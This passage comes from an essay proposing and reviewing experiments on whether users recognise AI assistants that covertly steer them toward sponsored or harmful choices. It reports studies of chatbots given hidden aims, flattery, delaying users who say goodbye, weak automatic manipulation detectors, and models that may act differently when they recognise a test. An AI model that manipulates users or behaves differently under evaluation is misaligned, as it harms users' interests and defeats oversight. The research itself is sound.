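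By the same standard, detecting the criterion change in the signal-detection example would take about 180 people, while detecting the small fall in d′ would take about 14,400. With 2,400 participants, researchers could reliably detect a change in d′ only if it was about 0.3 or larger. They could find out whether sympathy makes people much worse at recognising steering, but not whether it makes them slightly worse.

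In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), people exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with a chatbot, long enough to measure changes in belief. It would be reasonable to require at least five messages here too, then let participants leave whenever they liked. Some should come back for several more conversations over two weeks. Mayer and colleagues expect benevolence to matter more as a relationship develops, so a single conversation may understate the effect of sympathy on regular users.

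### How to deceive participants without harming them

Participants can't give fully informed consent, because knowing about the steering beforehand would spoil the test, but they can agree to a study that withholds some details until the end. Shen and colleagues, who also gave chatbots hidden incentives, treated their study as authorised deception and had an ethics board review it. They kept to everyday topics and avoided subjects such as self-harm and illegal activity.

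The proposed experiment should have similar limits. If a participant mentions self-harm, serious illness or a financial crisis, the conversation should stop and they should be told where to find help. A steering assistant may praise the sponsored guide, but it must not invent facts, discourage participants from seeing a doctor or pressure them to stay. Participants can leave early with full pay.

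In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) also excluded people whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress. This precaution is sensible, but it means such experiments reveal less about people who are already distressed, like Maria.

At the end of the study, the researchers should tell each participant which kind of assistant they had, who earned the commission, and that experts disagree about whether AI systems could feel anything. They should refund any money spent on a guide and let people withdraw their data. A debriefing can have side effects. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, found that people trusted AI assistants in general less after talking to a manipulative one and learning what it had been doing. Participants who talked to an honest assistant should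 therefore be told that it was honest. A follow-up survey a week later could check whether anyone was still upset or had become suspicious of all AI advice.

### What have similar experiments found?

Sabour and colleagues came closest to this design. They gave 233 people hypothetical financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. For the emotional problems, the harmful options were withdrawing, venting or blaming oneself. Participants discussed the options with a neutral agent, an agent with a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, or an agent with the same kind of aim and a list of psychological tactics.

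| | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: found the agent helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Emotional: mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Financial: found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Financial: mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |

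In the financial problems, about 60 percent of choices moved to a harmful option with either manipulative agent. The paper gives two different figures for the neutral agent, 28 and 36 percent.

In the emotional problems, people found the agent with a hidden aim as helpful as the neutral one, although it led them to harmful choices more than three times as often. If calling an agent helpful counts as trusting it, d′ for these two agents was about 0.03 in the emotional problems and 0.84 in the financial ones. These are rough figures from small groups, and someone can find an agent helpful while doubting its motives. The researchers didn't ask directly about ulterior motives, so more people may have been suspicious than mentioned it. Even so, the results suggest that steering may be harder to recognise in conversations like Maria's than in ones about shopping. Sabour and colleagues didn't vary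 the agents' sympathy, so their experiment can't show whether a kind tone made steering harder to recognise.

Smith and colleagues tested a way to protect people from manipulation by chatbots. Their 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice on everyday topics while it secretly promoted a harmful belief, such as that high-risk investments are generally beneficial. For about half of the participants, the chat window displayed a warning after the third reply. It also labelled manipulative replies and explained the tactic and the hidden incentive if people clicked on them.

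People's agreement with the harmful belief rose by an average of 15.3 points out of 100 without the warnings and 3.3 with them. Trust in the chatbot's good intentions was 5.02 out of 7 without warnings, clearly too high for a chatbot with a harmful objective, and 3.51 with them. Ratings of the chatbot's capability fell less than ratings of its ethics or reliability. People can evidently come to doubt an assistant's intentions more than its ability, which a single trust score would not show.

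But every chatbot in this study was manipulative, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. The warnings may have helped people recognise manipulation, or they may have made people just as suspicious of honest chatbots. Only an experiment that includes honest chatbots can distinguish these two effects.

The warnings were also unusually accurate, because the chatbot planned its tactics in advance and the interface had access to the plan. A real product would have to detect manipulation from the conversation. When Smith and colleagues tried this, a language model's labels agreed with those of two human readers hardly more than chance would predict, and the readers agreed only moderately with each other. Shen and colleagues scored 1,035 conversations on nine measures from existing tests of manipulation and persuasion, and only one was reliably, though weakly, related to how much people's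 beliefs changed. For now, researchers can't replace human participants with software that looks for manipulative language.

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) tested warnings from a separate program, shown as an animated dog beside the conversation. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered or steered them. Without warnings, people followed 71.7 percent of the manipulative recommendations. With warnings that appeared at the relevant moment, they followed 53.7 percent. When they also had to type a response to the warning, they followed 63.0 percent, which was not reliably different from either of the other rates. Each group had only about 30 people, too few to show whether having to respond made the warnings less effective.

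The warnings changed what people did without making them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Across all groups, 80 percent of participants never flagged a manipulative reply. Participants flagged flattery only 4 percent of the time and followed the recommendations that came with it 77 percent of the time. A researcher who measured only awareness would have concluded that the warnings failed.

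Disclosing a commercial interest seems to help less. The warning and "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment didn't reliably stop people from choosing promoted books. When the researchers later explained the promotion in full, people who had seen the labels lost about as much interest in keeping the book as those a chatbot had persuaded without any warning.

Developers could also make assistants sound less human. Kadambi and colleagues found that trust rose by about half a point out of 7 between minimal and medium warmth, and hardly at all between medium and maximal warmth. Toning down a very warm assistant might therefore not change trust unless the assistant became quite cold, and people found the coldest version less useful. A plain tone could even make it easier to steer users, as the experiments with AI sales agents suggest.

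### What if nobody knows how trustworthy an assistant is?

All these experiments depend on a right answer that the researchers set in advance. Nobody has such an answer for a deployed assistant like Maria's. Its developer may not know what aims the model has learned, and outsiders may not know what the company rewards. Even if researchers measure Maria's trust exactly, they may not be able to tell whether it is too high.

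Gulati and Oliver call for research on the gap between how trustworthy AI systems seem and how well they meet ethical standards. They also point out that a company may lose users' trust by being open about its system's errors and its use of personal data. A rise or fall in trust is therefore no evidence that an assistant has become more or less trustworthy.

One partial solution is to count particular behaviours instead of trying to measure overall trustworthiness. Researchers could ask users how often an assistant would recommend the overpriced sponsored flight in the travel tests, and compare the guesses with the measured rates. Someone who guessed 5 percent for both Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude 4.5 Opus would trust both too much and miss the large difference between them. They could do the same for how often an assistant accepts a user's factual mistake or tries to delay a user who says goodbye.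 But these figures apply only to one version of a model under particular instructions, and they can't cover a behaviour that nobody thought to test.

Even if testers find no steering in 300 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That upper limit would be useful to someone planning a holiday, but for an assistant with a million conversations a day, it would allow 10,000 cases of steering a day. The estimate also holds only if the assistant behaves the same way with real users as in tests, which is doubtful for models that can recognise a test.

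Researchers can sometimes tell which of two assistants deserves more trust without knowing how much either deserves. For example, if a company instructs an assistant to promote a paid plan, the assistant becomes less trustworthy on that subject, and users who judge well should trust it less. Researchers could use the AuditBench models for such comparisons, because they can compare a model that was deliberately made to flatter users with the same model without that change.

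Researchers could also judge trust partly by what happens later. A month after an assistant recommends a paid plan, they could check whether its claims about the plan were true, whether the person still uses the plan, and whether that person would have bought it knowing what the company earned. This works better for thousands of users than for one, because honest advice sometimes turns out badly and people may never find out what a better adviser would have told them. If the people who trusted their assistant most were also the most likely to regret its advice, that would be good evidence of misplaced trust, even if nobody knew what the assistant was aiming at.
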